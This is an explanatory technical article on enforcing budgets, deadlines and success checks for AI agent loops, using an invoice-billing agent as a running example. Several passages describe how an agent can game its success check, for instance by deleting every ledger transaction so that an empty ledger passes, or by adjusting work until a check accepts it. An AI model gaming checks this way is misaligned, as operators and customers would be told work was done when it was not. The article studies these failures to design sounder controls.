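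The verdict on an unreadable file depends on whether the agent owns it. To prevent tampering, a careful builder already keeps a list of files that the agent may not change. If the unreadable file is on that list, the verdict is "unable to judge". A call to the check with malformed arguments gets the same verdict. If the file belongs to the agent, the check must judge it, and normally rejects a missing or broken file. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, for any check that follows this rule and always finishes, exactly one of the three verdicts applies. The controller can determine which one from the files and the list, without consulting the agent.

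The rule also covers empty work. If there was nothing to check, that is a finding about what the agent did, and the check should report it to the agent. Before the researchers wrote the rule down, 24 of their checks reported empty or malformed work as an inability to judge, so agents that could have repaired a broken file lost the whole run. The mistake also distorted the researchers' statistics, because 84 of 233 test cases were excluded as "not judged" and the error rate for the rest looked perfect.

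Their proof concerns files in a folder, whereas the billing check queries live systems. When the billing system is down, the builder has no file owner to consult but can ask much the same question, which is whether the agent could have fixed the problem. It could not, so an outage means "unable to judge". An adversarial model might deliberately cause an outage by flooding the billing system with requests, but that would only replace one declared failure with another.

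Some requirements are hard to express in code, such as whether the email explains the credit clearly. The builder can add a second language model as a judge, provided the result has to pass both the judge and the ordinary check. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that such a judge, however poor, cannot increase the number of wrong passes, because the result still has to pass the ordinary check. Its mistakes can only cause more good work to be rejected. If passing either one were enough, a customer's email that fooled the judge could get a wrong credit through.

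### How often a check passes bad work

An independent check can still be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the checks of their own catalogue of 69 loops, which had passed review and shipped. Many of these checks passed when there was nothing to check. In one loop, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the check tested whether debits equalled credits and every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so deleting all the transactions was the easiest way to pass. The agent's instructions forbade deletions, but no code tested for them.

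The billing check could fail in the same way. "No line on the invoice exceeds the contract price" is true of an invoice with no lines. The remedy is to check first that all the original lines are still there, for example by using line numbers recorded before the run.

A check can also go wrong if it gets its answer from the agent. If the billing check read "email sent: yes" in the agent's notes instead of consulting the mail server, the agent would control the result. Auditors found three faults of this type in Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine. In one, the engine required a non-empty explanation for every pass, but it tested this by calling a function that the explanation object could redefine, so an empty explanation could count as non-empty.

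To measure how often the checks passed bad work, the researchers took results that had already passed, damaged them automatically and ran the checks again. For the first set, they deleted a file's content or replaced it with blank space or filler text. The checks passed 0 of 171 damaged results, but the researchers had already used this set to find and repair defects in the checks, so the zero mainly shows that they had repaired the defects this set could expose.

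The researchers then froze the checks and applied a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure and removed its content. This time the checks passed 14 of 60 damaged results (23.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14.4 to 35.4). One of the 14 was a data processing agreement with all its clause headings and no text under any of them. The researchers had already fixed this flaw in a check for operating manuals but not in three similar checks. The checks accepted all of the harmlessly altered results in both tests, 62 in one and 35 in the other, so they were not too strict.

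The work is a preprint, and the authors measured their own system using tasks, checks and methods of damage from the same project. The second test originally showed 21 wrong passes out of 67, and the researchers removed seven after deciding that the damage had not broken those results. For example, one check required that no test contain a fixed waiting time, and emptying the tests had also removed the waiting times. The exclusions seem reasonable, but the researchers made them without anyone from outside the project.

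The 23.3 per cent is also not the chance that a reported success is false, because that chance depends on how often agents produce hollow work. The exact rate matters less under the adversarial model assumption, because one gap in the check is enough if the model may return exactly the result that gets through it. "Success" in the bounded guarantee therefore means only that the check passed. A larger budget also has a drawback, since each further attempt gives bad work another chance to pass.

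### What the caller receives at the limit

Most agent frameworks have a limit, but they differ in what happens when a run reaches it. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for representing agents as graphs, raises an exception, an error that interrupts the calling program unless the program handles it. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes this as protection against infinite loops. OpenAI's Agents SDK also raises an exception, according to Hou and colleagues. Anthropic's kit returns a result message with an error status. A plain loop with a fixed number of rounds returns whatever it produced last, according to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*.

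| System | What the limit counts | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps of the graph | An exception, `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | An exception, `MaxTurnsExceeded` |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns | A result message with the status `error_max_turns` |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine | Attempts | The outcome HALT |
| Plain loop with `max_iterations` | Rounds | The last draft, which looks like any other answer |

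The CrewAI framework has a `max_iter` setting, and Microsoft's Agent Framework limits the rounds of function calls within a request. Before relying on any such setting, a builder should make a test run hit the limit and check what the run returns.

The last row of the table is the dangerous one. If the billing agent runs out of steps, its latest text might be "I have reviewed the contract and will now issue the credit." A program that forwards the agent's final text would send this to the customer. She would reasonably expect a credit that nobody will issue, the company's dashboard would count the case as completed, and no operator would get an alert. The bounded guarantee rules this out because it requires that the caller be able to tell a declared failure from a success.

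The last draft may not be the best one. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, choosing the highest-scoring round for each question raised the average quality score by 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with always taking the sixth and last round. Part of that gain is an artefact, because the experiment used the same noisy score to choose the round and to measure the result. Still, a system that returns a partial result at the limit should label it as unfinished and needn't assume that the latest version is the best.

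An exception is harder to overlook, but it is not yet a declared failure. If no code catches it, the program crashes and the customer gets no message. The controller should catch the framework's exception, or read its status code, and convert it to BUDGET_SPENT.

The operator may still have to find out why the run reached the limit. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* explains that the exception often means the graph has an infinite loop, but that a complex graph may reach the default limit without a fault. The operator needs to change the code if there is an infinite loop, or raise the limit if the graph is just complex.

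A framework's default limit is a weak basis for a guarantee because the builder may not know the number, and its unit may not match the one in the promise. A graph can have one node for the model and another for its tools, so one step of the billing agent could use two graph steps, and a limit of 12 would stop the agent after six of its own steps. Hou and colleagues also note that developers sometimes omit a framework's limit, set it too high to matter, or attach it to code outside the loop. The builder should set N explicitly, in the unit of the promise, and apply it to the loop that queries the model.

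## Choosing the size of the budget

The termination proof holds for any N, so a controller is guaranteed to stop whether its budget is 12 steps or 12,000. The builder has to choose N based on how the agent usually behaves, which the proof does not cover. If the budget is too small, the billing agent gives up on invoices it could have corrected. If it is too large, customers wait longer, the company pays for steps that achieve nothing, and bad work gets more chances to pass the success check.

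### Steps, tokens, money and time

A budget can limit several quantities, and each leaves something uncontrolled. (Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. Vendors usually charge by the token.)

| Unit | What a limit on it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The number of model replies | The length of each reply, the tools it triggers and the time it takes |
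| Tool calls | The load on outside systems and the number of changes to them | Replies that call no tool, and the difference between reading a contract and issuing a credit |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model processes | Charges for tools, and time spent waiting for them |
| Money | The bill | The customer's wait, and any usage that the vendor doesn't report |
| Elapsed time | The customer's wait | How much the agent does in that time |

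Steps are a good unit for the guarantee because the controller can refuse to start the next one, but they are a poor guide to cost. The prompt grows with every step, and the model processes the whole prompt each time. If the billing agent's prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model processes 90,000 tokens over 12 steps and 324,000 over 24. Doubling the step budget therefore makes the worst case 3.6 times as expensive, before any discount for repeated text.

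A spending limit works only if the controller can track what the agent has spent. The engine built by Bhardwaj and colleagues classifies an agent program as unmetered if it cannot report its token use. If the run has a spending cap, the engine then fails the run and names the provider, because treating the missing figure as zero would let the agent spend without limit.

Builders usually combine limits and end the run at whichever comes first. Bhardwaj and colleagues' manifest, a settings file completed before the run, can limit attempts, tokens and elapsed time, and can end a run that has stopped making progress. An extra limit can only shorten a run, so the proof for the step budget still holds. Each limit needs its own end state so that an operator can tell which one ended the run. If time ran out at step 4, for example, the operator should look for a slow billing system before granting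 more steps.

Limits at different levels multiply, so ten attempts of up to 12 steps each allow 120 steps. For a job made of several tasks, where a late failure can send earlier work back for repair, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the total number of attempts is at most (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …). R is the number of repair rounds allowed for the whole job, and each m is one task's attempt limit. With two repair rounds, three tasks with limits of 4, 4 and 2 could take 30 attempts. The bound is reached only if every round repeats every task in full, so most jobs will use fewer.

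### From a success rate to a number of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To succeed with probability at least 1 − d, the builder needs that chance to be no more than d, which means

n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 8.4, so the builder should allow nine attempts. Most runs would stop well before that, and the average run would use 3.2 attempts.

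The formula fails badly when tasks differ in difficulty. In each row of this table, 30 per cent of first attempts succeed:

| Mix of tasks | Success within nine attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.3 | 96% | 9 |
| Half have p = 0.55, half have p = 0.05 | 68% | 45 |
| 80% have p = 0.375, 20% are unsolvable | 79% | No number is enough |

A builder who measured only first attempts could not tell these cases apart. In the last case, no budget can raise the success rate above 80 per cent, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to issue credits over a certain amount.

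Each failure is also evidence that the task is hard. In the last row, about 19 in 20 of the tasks still unfinished after nine attempts are unsolvable, so a tenth attempt would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time, rather than the 30 per cent the formula predicts.

The adversarial model assumption lets the model return anything, so there is no fixed chance of success, p. The company can still prove that the billing agent stops within 12 steps, but the claim that it corrects 95 per cent of invoices within that limit is a statistical one about one model and one sample of invoices. A mistaken estimate of p leads to more declared failures but doesn't affect the proof. If the vendor replaces the model, the proof still holds, but the company has to measure the success rate again.

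### Using the 4/δ bound to set a limit

Dantas and colleagues offer their average of 4/δ tries as a planning figure. It comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, so earlier failures cannot affect later tries. The chain also assumes that δ is fixed at all four stages and that work never moves back to an earlier stage. It can end only in the state "Verified" and has no failure state.

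Even if these assumptions hold, the average is too low to use as a limit. With δ = 0.3 the average is 13.3 tries, and a limit of 13 would cut off 42 per cent of runs. To let 95 per cent finish, the builder needs a limit of 24, the smallest number of tries that gives at least four successes with probability at least 0.95.

The theorem also bounds how many runs last unusually long, which sounds more useful for setting a limit, but the proof of this bound contains an error. It treats the matrix of moves between unfinished stages as diagonal, which would mean the work never moves from one unfinished stage to another, although the theorem's matrix allows such moves. With δ = 0.5 and the constant defined in the proof, the published bound implies that at most about 0.2 per cent of runs last beyond 12 tries, while the researchers' own Markov chain gives 7.3 per cent.

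A realistic δ is hard to find. Dantas and colleagues list success rates from earlier papers, ranging from 0.36 to 0.88, as typical values. One comes from Baldur, a system that wrote complete proofs for 47.9 per cent of a set of theorems on the first attempt. The formula instead requires the chance that a second attempt succeeds on a theorem where the first one failed, and the table above shows how far apart the two rates can be.

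### Measuring the agent's own curve

A more reliable method is to measure how the success rate rises with the budget on the agent's own tasks. The company could run a few hundred past invoices through a test copy of the billing system with a generous limit, say 40 steps, and record the step at which each run passed the check. The success rate for a limit of 12 is then the share of runs that passed by step 12, and the same runs give the rate for every other limit up to 40. Plotting these rates shows where extra steps stop helping. The rates are still estimates, since even 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

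The sample has to include hard tasks. After Bhardwaj and colleagues corrected the settings of the agent that had failed every task, all four agents completed all four tasks on the first of four permitted attempts. For those tasks, a limit of one would have worked as well as a limit of four. The researchers point out that any competent agent would repair the faults at once, so the result gives no guidance on harder work.

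The builder could also put the number of remaining steps in the prompt. This doesn't affect the proof, because an adversarial model can ignore the number. It might raise the success rate by prompting the agent to send the email before the budget runs out, or lower it by making the agent skim the contract. The builder can find out by running the same invoices with and without the number. If the prompt includes the number, a run with a limit of 40 no longer shows what would have happened with a limit of 12, so the builder has to test each limit separately.

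### Ending a run that has stalled

A run that has stopped making progress is unlikely to need the rest of its budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues' controller therefore has a no-progress window, w, and halts after w attempts in a row that change nothing. If m is the attempt limit and j* is the last attempt that made progress (0 if none did), the run ends after at most min(m, w + j*) attempts.

The researchers tested this with w = 3 and m = 10, using a scripted worker that they programmed to stall after a set number of useful attempts:

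| Last useful attempt (j*) | Limit by the formula | Attempts made | Saved out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | min(10, 3 + 0) = 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | min(10, 3 + 1) = 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | min(10, 3 + 2) = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | min(10, 3 + 4) = 7 | 7 | 3 |

The test confirms the controller's arithmetic but doesn't measure any model's behavior. The time saved could be large in practice, since seven attempts by a real agent would take nearly six minutes at the median speed the researchers measured.

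The window cannot replace the attempt limit. An adversarial model can change a comma in every attempt and so appear to make progress indefinitely. A poor measure of progress, such as a file's timestamp, has the same effect. In both cases the run wastes attempts until it reaches the attempt limit, where it is still guaranteed to end.

A short window can also stop a run that would have succeeded. The billing agent changes nothing while it reads the invoice and the contract, and issues the credit in step 3. If the controller counted steps and used a window of three, it would stop an agent that needed to read one more document just before that agent acted. The window should be longer than the longest stretch without a change in the successful test runs.

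The builder needs to test the window on a run that stalls, because a successful run never triggers it. For some time, Bhardwaj and colleagues' window could not work for agents that ran as separate programs. The code compared the files with a copy from the start of the run, so after one early change, every later attempt looked productive even if it changed nothing.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tests a stopping rule based on whether successive drafts still differ in meaning. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. Software converts each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures the distance between consecutive drafts. The loop stops when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. A fuller version also has a judge model score every draft and stops when the score no longer rises.

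The experiment used about 80 difficult questions from HotpotQA, a set whose answers require combining facts from several documents. The author tuned the thresholds on 20 questions and tested them on the other 60. For each question, the models produced six rounds of drafts once, and every stopping rule then worked from the same drafts, so differences in the results come from the rules alone. The table compares each rule with always running six rounds, which scored 0.670 out of 1 for quality:

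| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts stop changing (no judge) | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version with judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Fixed limit of three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Fixed limit of one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

The full version ran the fewest rounds of the three adaptive rules but was by far the most expensive, because it used a judge in every round. Counting only rounds would have made it look the most economical. The critic's approval never stopped a run early.

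The rule without a judge saved tokens, which the paper presents as its main success. But a fixed limit of three rounds saved more at about the same quality, and a single round saved the most. The sensible conclusion is that six rounds were too many for these questions, which a builder could have learned by trying smaller limits. The study could formally rule out a quality loss of more than 0.02 only for the single round, not for the rule without a judge. The single round's apparent gain of 0.030 could be chance, and the scores are a noisy measure of quality because they all come from the same small model (8 billion parameters) that wrote the answers.

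### Sizing the time limit

All 69 loops in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue declared a time limit. In 65 of them, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, which averages six seconds per attempt if all ten are used. The tests passed because they used a demonstration worker that took only 0.4 seconds, and because the controller checked the time only between attempts.

The researchers timed real agents, using four commercial products on four tasks. A turn is one complete run of the agent program, so it corresponds to an attempt. The 31 completed turns took a median of 48.3 seconds. A quarter took more than 72.5 seconds, and the slowest took 270.6. The researchers write that the old limit could not accommodate even one real turn. That is slightly overstated, since a median turn would just fit, though a second one would not.

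They replaced the limit with a rule:

time limit = m × 90 s + r

Here m is the attempt limit and r is the wind-down reserve, the part of the declared time that the controller keeps for a safe stop. Ten attempts now get 900 seconds plus the reserve. The 90 seconds per attempt is the 75th percentile of turn times, 72.5 seconds, rounded up generously. The researchers preferred the percentile to the maximum because it was the same in both rounds of measurement, while the maximum rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. A time limit based on the slowest turn would also almost never take effect before the attempt limit did.

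The rule assumes that fast turns will offset slow ones. One turn of 270 seconds still leaves 70 seconds for each of the other nine, but an agent that takes 100 seconds on every turn will finish only nine turns before time runs out. The builder should therefore measure turn times with the model and tools the agent will run with, and measure them again when either changes.

Suppose the company finds that three-quarters of the billing agent's steps finish within about 15 seconds, including the tool calls and the success check, and that a safe stop needs up to a minute. With a 12-step budget, the limit is 12 × 15 s + 60 s = 240 s, of which 180 seconds are for work. If the billing system slows down and each step takes 20 seconds, the work time will run out after nine steps. The agent will still stop within 240 seconds, but more invoices will end in declared failure.

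The customer's wait can be longer than the time limit if the limit doesn't cover the success check. Bhardwaj and colleagues let a check finish even after the deadline, because an interrupted check produces no verdict. A run can therefore last for the time limit plus the check's limit. The two limits are equal by default in their software, so a run with a 240-second limit could take 480 seconds. A company that tells customers to expect an answer within four minutes has to fit the check into those four minutes.

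### What a larger budget costs

If a check passes a bad result with probability α, and the agent submits a bad result in each of m attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. With α = 0.02 and m = 12, that is 21.5 per cent.

This figure applies to tasks the agent cannot do, because on other tasks a correct result will usually end the run first. If 200 of 1,000 invoices are unsolvable, the company would tell about 43 customers that it had corrected an invoice that was still wrong, compared with four if the agent had a single attempt at each invoice.

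Late attempts are the least worthwhile. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of tasks are unsolvable, a tenth attempt has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding and, with α = 0.02, about the same chance of wrongly passing the check. A success reported at that point is about as likely to be false as true, which is a good reason to stop sooner even if tokens cost nothing.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but with a deterministic check they aren't. If the agent submits the same wrong credit again, the check rejects it again. The billing agent's check runs after every step, but a step that only reads the contract doesn't change the result, so it adds no new chance of a wrong pass. The risk depends on how many different wrong results the agent submits, so the real figure may be well below 21.5 per cent.

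It may also be higher. An agent that is told why each attempt was rejected can adjust its work until the check accepts it, without making the work correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider this the most likely way for the formula to fail, but they had too few runs to measure whether α rises from one attempt to the next. They also note that the usual reliability figures don't show the problem, because a system that allows ten attempts reports its successes in the same way as a system that allows one. The company should record how many attempts each success took, and audit successes from later attempts more often.

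Harm from the agent's actions can accumulate in the same way. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a safeguard that fails in 5 per cent of iterations will more likely than not fail at least once in 14 iterations, if the failures are independent. A smaller step budget reduces this risk, but it also leaves the agent fewer steps for the harmless reading it needs to do. The company can limit the dangerous action directly by having the controller refuse a second credit in any run, and keep the 12 steps for everything else.

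## Enforcing the limit across hung calls, retries, sub-agents and restarts

The termination proof assumes that every call returns. If the billing system, the model's server or the success check never responds, the controller never gets back to comparing the step count with 12, and the limit has no effect. The controller can make the assumption true by cutting off calls that take too long, which requires a clock.

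### Cutting off a call

A per-call timeout limits how long the controller waits for one answer. When it expires, the controller records an error as the call's result, and the step can finish. Suppose the billing agent's controller waits up to 60 seconds for the model and 20 seconds for each tool call or success check, and accepts at most three tool calls per reply. A step then takes at most 60 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 140 seconds, and 12 steps take at most 28 minutes. Without the cap on tool calls, the time per step would have no fixed limit, because an adversarial model's reply could contain a thousand of them.

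Twenty-eight minutes is far longer than the 240 seconds the company allowed for this agent, of which 180 were for work. The controller therefore needs an overall deadline as well. Before each call, it sets the timeout to the usual value or the working time left, whichever is shorter. A model call that starts after 170 seconds gets 10 seconds instead of 60.

A tool that normally runs for a long time can send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals. The controller can stop waiting for the tool if no heartbeat arrives for, say, 30 seconds. This detects a dead tool before its deadline, but the deadline is still needed because a tool stuck in a loop may keep sending heartbeats.

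Giving up on a call does not stop the work behind it. If the tool is a separate program on the same machine, the controller has to kill it and any programs it started, or they may keep changing files after the run has ended. The controller cannot kill a process on someone else's server, so the credit may still go through after a call to the billing system times out.

The clock replaces the assumption that every call returns with several others:

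- The clock only moves forward. A computer's time of day can jump backwards when the machine corrects it, so the controller should measure elapsed time with a monotonic clock, which never does.
- The timer runs separately from the call. If the same thread of the program waits for the answer and checks the time, a hung call blocks the check.
- The operating system can kill the process, and does so promptly. A promise in seconds needs a small margin for this.
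- The machine stays on, or something outside it notices that it has gone off.

These are still assumptions, but an engineer can test each of them without knowing anything about the model.

### A 120-second limit that allowed 300 seconds

A time limit in a settings file has no effect unless code enforces it. One loop tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues had a declared limit of 120 seconds, but a single attempt ran for more than 300 seconds. It stopped only because the runner, the component that launches the agent program, had a default timeout of 300 seconds, which the loop's author had not chosen.

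The controller checked the elapsed time against the limit only at the start of each attempt, so it could prevent a new attempt from starting late but could not stop one already running. The software validated the limit, displayed it before the run and copied it into the log, so everything an operator could inspect looked right.

The researchers now enforce the limit in two places. The controller measures the remaining time immediately before it starts an attempt, and the runner waits for that long or for its own timeout, whichever is shorter. An earlier version calculated the remaining time only once, when it set up the loop, so an attempt that started 100 seconds into a 120-second run would still have received the full allowance.

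The log also records which of the two limits ended the attempt. A run stopped by the loop's own limit ends in HALT, with that limit named, while a run stopped by the runner's timeout ends in ERROR. The operator needs to know which it was because the loop's author sets the loop's limit and whoever deploys the software sets the timeout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking, for each limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. If no test would, the limit is only a label. In their own test, with the enforcement removed from one runner, a run with a 2-second limit took 60.1 seconds.

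One gap remains in their software when a programmer sets up a loop directly in code and leaves out the time limit. The success check then gets no timeout either, so a hung check can hold the run open indefinitely. Their theorem about elapsed time still holds, but it doesn't cover that loop because it requires a declared limit.

The framework for agent budgets in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) has the same weakness. Ye and Tan classify time limits as fully enforceable by checking the elapsed time before each action, which is the check that failed above. In one of their experiments, runs with a 10-second timeout took 12.5 seconds on average, so at least some exceeded the limit.

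### Deadlines in Kubernetes, Temporal and Step Functions

General-purpose schedulers have enforced deadlines for years, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, Temporal keeps long workflows going through crashes, and AWS Step Functions runs workflows in Amazon's cloud. Their settings cover different things:

| System | Setting | What it limits | What the builder still has to add |
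|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Jobs | `activeDeadlineSeconds` | The running time of the job, whatever its code is doing | A declared failure, since a killed program cannot report one |
| Temporal | `scheduleToCloseTimeout` | One activity (a unit of work), including all its retries | A limit for the whole run, if it has several activities |
| AWS Step Functions | A timeout and a retry cap for each task | The length of a task and the number of tries | The worst-case total for the task and the run |

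How a time limit applies to retries greatly affects how long a task can run. Suppose a task has a 60-second limit and two retries. If the limit covers all the tries together, as Temporal's does, the task ends within 60 seconds. If the limit restarts with each try, the task can take 180 seconds, plus any pauses between tries.

A scheduler's deadline still works when the controller has hung. But the scheduler doesn't take the agent's end states into account, and it may kill the success check halfway through, leaving no verdict.

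The billing company could use both kinds of deadline. With a 240-second limit and a 20-second success check, the controller should end every run within about 260 seconds, so the scheduler could kill any run still active at 300 seconds. A separate program would then record CONTROLLER_FAULT for that run.

### How nested limits multiply

Suppose that in each of its 12 steps the billing agent calls a sub-agent, another agent loop that researches one clause of the contract. The sub-agent has a limit of 10 steps. If the model's server returns an error, the software tries the call again, up to three tries in all. The sub-agents can then make

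12 × 10 × 3 = 360 calls

to the model, not counting the billing agent's own. At a 60-second timeout per call, they could take six hours one after another. If the vendor's client library also makes three tries of its own each time, the figure rises to 1,080.

Each of these limits looks modest, and different people may have set them in different files. The billing agent still takes at most 12 steps, but that number is a poor guide to how much work the company has authorized.

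The problem is worse when sub-agents can start their own sub-agents. If each new agent receives a fresh limit of 10 steps, the billing agent can start a sub-agent, which starts another in its first step, and so on without end, even though no agent exceeds its limit. A cap on depth makes the total finite, but it can still be very large. With three levels of 10-step agents below the billing agent, the lowest level alone can take 12 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 12,000 steps.

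### Handing a budget from parent to child

Ye and Tan cite a press report about a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team had set no budget or stopping condition, and discovered the problem when it received a bill for $47,000. The eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compare all offer iteration limits and timeouts, but none has a built-in rule for dividing one budget among several agents.

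Their rule is conservation. For each resource, such as tokens or web searches, the agents together may use no more than the total:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

Here c₁ is what the first agent has used, and B is the budget for the whole job. Before work starts, the parent reserves some of the budget, typically 10 to 15 per cent, and divides the rest equally, by expected difficulty, or by request. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool.

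Suppose the whole billing job may make 100 calls to the model. The parent gives a sub-agent 30 of them and deducts them from its own allowance, which leaves 70. The sub-agent uses 18 and returns the other 12, so the parent has 82. The parent has to deduct the calls before the sub-agent starts, because otherwise two sub-agents starting together could receive the same 30.

The proof that a single loop terminates now also covers an agent and all its sub-agents. The decreasing quantity is the total number of calls they have left. Moving calls between parent and child doesn't change this total, and each model query, including a retry, lowers it by one. A chain of sub-agents can no longer go on forever, because every call at every level counts toward the same limit of 100.

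Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. Researcher, analyser and reporter agents worked in turn and shared a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation in 50 trials, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the controller stopped it.

Both statements can be true because the violation count concerns allocation, and the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. Any controller can ensure that with simple arithmetic, but it is harder to control how many tokens the agents consume. The overrun of 16,000 tokens was larger than a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent would have covered, so the job would have exceeded its total if the other agents had used their full shares.

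The overrun was possible because the software receives a call's token count only after the call returns. It can block the next call but can't shorten the current one. Ye and Tan acknowledge this limitation and suggest that vendors let customers reserve tokens in advance.

A controller can enforce a token budget itself if it can count the tokens in the prompt and the vendor enforces a maximum reply length. Before each call, it reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest possible reply, and it refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small. With 5,000 tokens left, it would refuse a call with a 4,000-token prompt and a reply of up to 2,000. Some budget will go unused, but the limit will hold even when several agents make calls at once.

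In another of their experiments, a coding agent and a reviewing agent worked on 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, the agents used 90 per cent fewer tokens (3,461 on average, against 34,606) and solved 37 problems instead of 42. Because both limits changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which one reduced token use. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

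The limited agents also received prompts showing how much of their budget remained. They used an average of 3,461 tokens out of 50,000, so the token limit must rarely have stopped them. The prompts and fewer rounds probably account for most of the saving.

### Graphs in which finished work stays finished

A larger job is often a graph of tasks, where an arrow from one task to another means the second must wait for the first. The company could split the billing job into three tasks, each with its own agent loop: A finds the error, B issues the credit and C notifies the customer.

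Wei (2026) gives a time bound for such graphs in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, which proposes the Graph Harness. The graph must have no cycles, and it must not change while the job runs. Each task v has a timeout τ and a number of permitted retries b. The whole job then takes at most the sum, over all tasks, of

τ × (b + 1)

plus the time limits for any tasks that wait for a person. The "+ 1" is for the initial try. If the three billing tasks have timeouts of 60, 30 and 30 seconds and permit 3, 2 and 4 retries, the job takes at most 60 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 30 × 5 = 480 seconds. Independent tasks can run in parallel, so a job may finish much sooner.

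The proof first shows that the job cannot get stuck. In a graph without cycles, as long as any task is unfinished, at least one depends on no other unfinished task, so it can start, continue or fail. Each task can use only its own timeouts and retries. Once a task has succeeded or failed, nothing reopens it. Wei calls this terminal stability, and the sum depends on it because a reopened task would need its time again.

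The published proof is a sketch and contains a small error. It counts state changes as if a task could pass through each unfinished state only once, but every retry sends the task back to "pending". The time bound still holds after correction because it includes the retries.

The theorem also covers only one version of the plan. If retries and small changes to the tasks' settings cannot fix a failure, the Graph Harness can draw up a new plan with new tasks and new limits. A builder who wants to bound the entire job therefore has to limit the number of plans as well. Wei presents the Graph Harness as a design, with no implementation or experimental results.

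### Graphs in which a failure reruns earlier work

Suppose task C, while preparing the email, finds that the credit doesn't match the contract. Retrying C won't help, because the mistake is in A. In what Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair, C sends the work back, and A and every task that depends on it run again with their attempt limits reset. They cap the number of repair rounds in the whole run at R.

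Their bound on the total number of attempts is (R + 1) times the sum of the attempt limits. If A, B and C have limits of 4, 3 and 5 attempts and R is 1, the run can make at most

(1 + 1) × (4 + 3 + 5) = 24 attempts.

If each attempt can take 12 steps, that is 288 steps.

Counting down the remaining attempts no longer proves that the run ends, because a repair raises the count. The proof instead tracks two numbers, the repair rounds left and the attempts left in the current round. This is one possible run:

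| Event | Repair rounds left | Attempts left in the round |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 1 | 12 |
| A passes on its second attempt | 1 | 10 |
| B passes on its first attempt | 1 | 9 |
| C fails five times | 1 | 4 |
| A repair restarts all three tasks | 0 | 12 |
| The same things happen again | 0 | 4 |

After the last row C has failed again and no repair rounds are left, so the run ends in HALT after 16 attempts.

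The proof compares the pairs by repair rounds first, and by attempts only when the rounds are equal, so (0, 12) is smaller than (1, 4). Every attempt and every repair makes the pair smaller. This cannot go on forever, because the number of rounds can drop only R times, and between those drops the number of attempts can fall only from 12 to zero. The controller also does some work that changes neither number, such as starting a task, but it starts each task at most once per round.

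A weighted sum of the two numbers, 12 times the repair rounds left plus the attempts left, gives the bound directly. The weighting is needed because the repair in the table raises the plain sum from 5 to 12, but lowers the weighted sum from 16 to 12. The weighted sum starts at 24, and each attempt lowers it by one. No repair can raise it, because a round never has more than 12 attempts. The run therefore cannot contain more than 24 attempts.

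If C could send work back only to B, the second round would involve only B and C, and the limit would be 12 + 8 = 20. Bhardwaj and colleagues publish the looser figure because an operator can calculate it from the settings file without tracing the graph.

To cap repairs, the count of repairs used has to carry over when a repair restarts a task. Suppose instead that each task is allowed one repair, and restarting a task restores this allowance along with its attempts. Task P fails and uses its repair to restart Q. Then Q fails and uses its repair to restart P, which gives P its repair back. P fails again and restarts Q, and the two can continue like this forever without either exceeding its allowance.

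Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the repair budget has to be global. Their software rejects a graph that permits repairs without a global cap, or whose tasks specify different caps. But the problem in the example is that restarting a task restores its repairs. If P and Q had one repair each and nothing restored them, the run could contain at most two repairs.

The example also departs from the researchers' rules, which let a task restart only tasks it depends on, so P and Q could not restart each other. But a one-way dependency is enough to cause the problem. When C restarts A, C runs again later, and if its repair attempt has been restored by then, it can restart A again. A single counter for the whole run is a sensible precaution because it belongs to no task, so restarting a task need not reset it.

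### Whether to allow repairs

Wei considered letting a failed task reopen earlier ones but ruled it out. If finished work stays finished, the scheduler can rely on it permanently, and an engineer investigating a failure knows which version of the plan was in force. Wei also looked for endless recovery loops in existing projects and found them in three of four graph-based systems and in none of seven built as state machines, where fixed rules govern each change of state. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and, as Wei notes, other reviewers might classify the projects differently.

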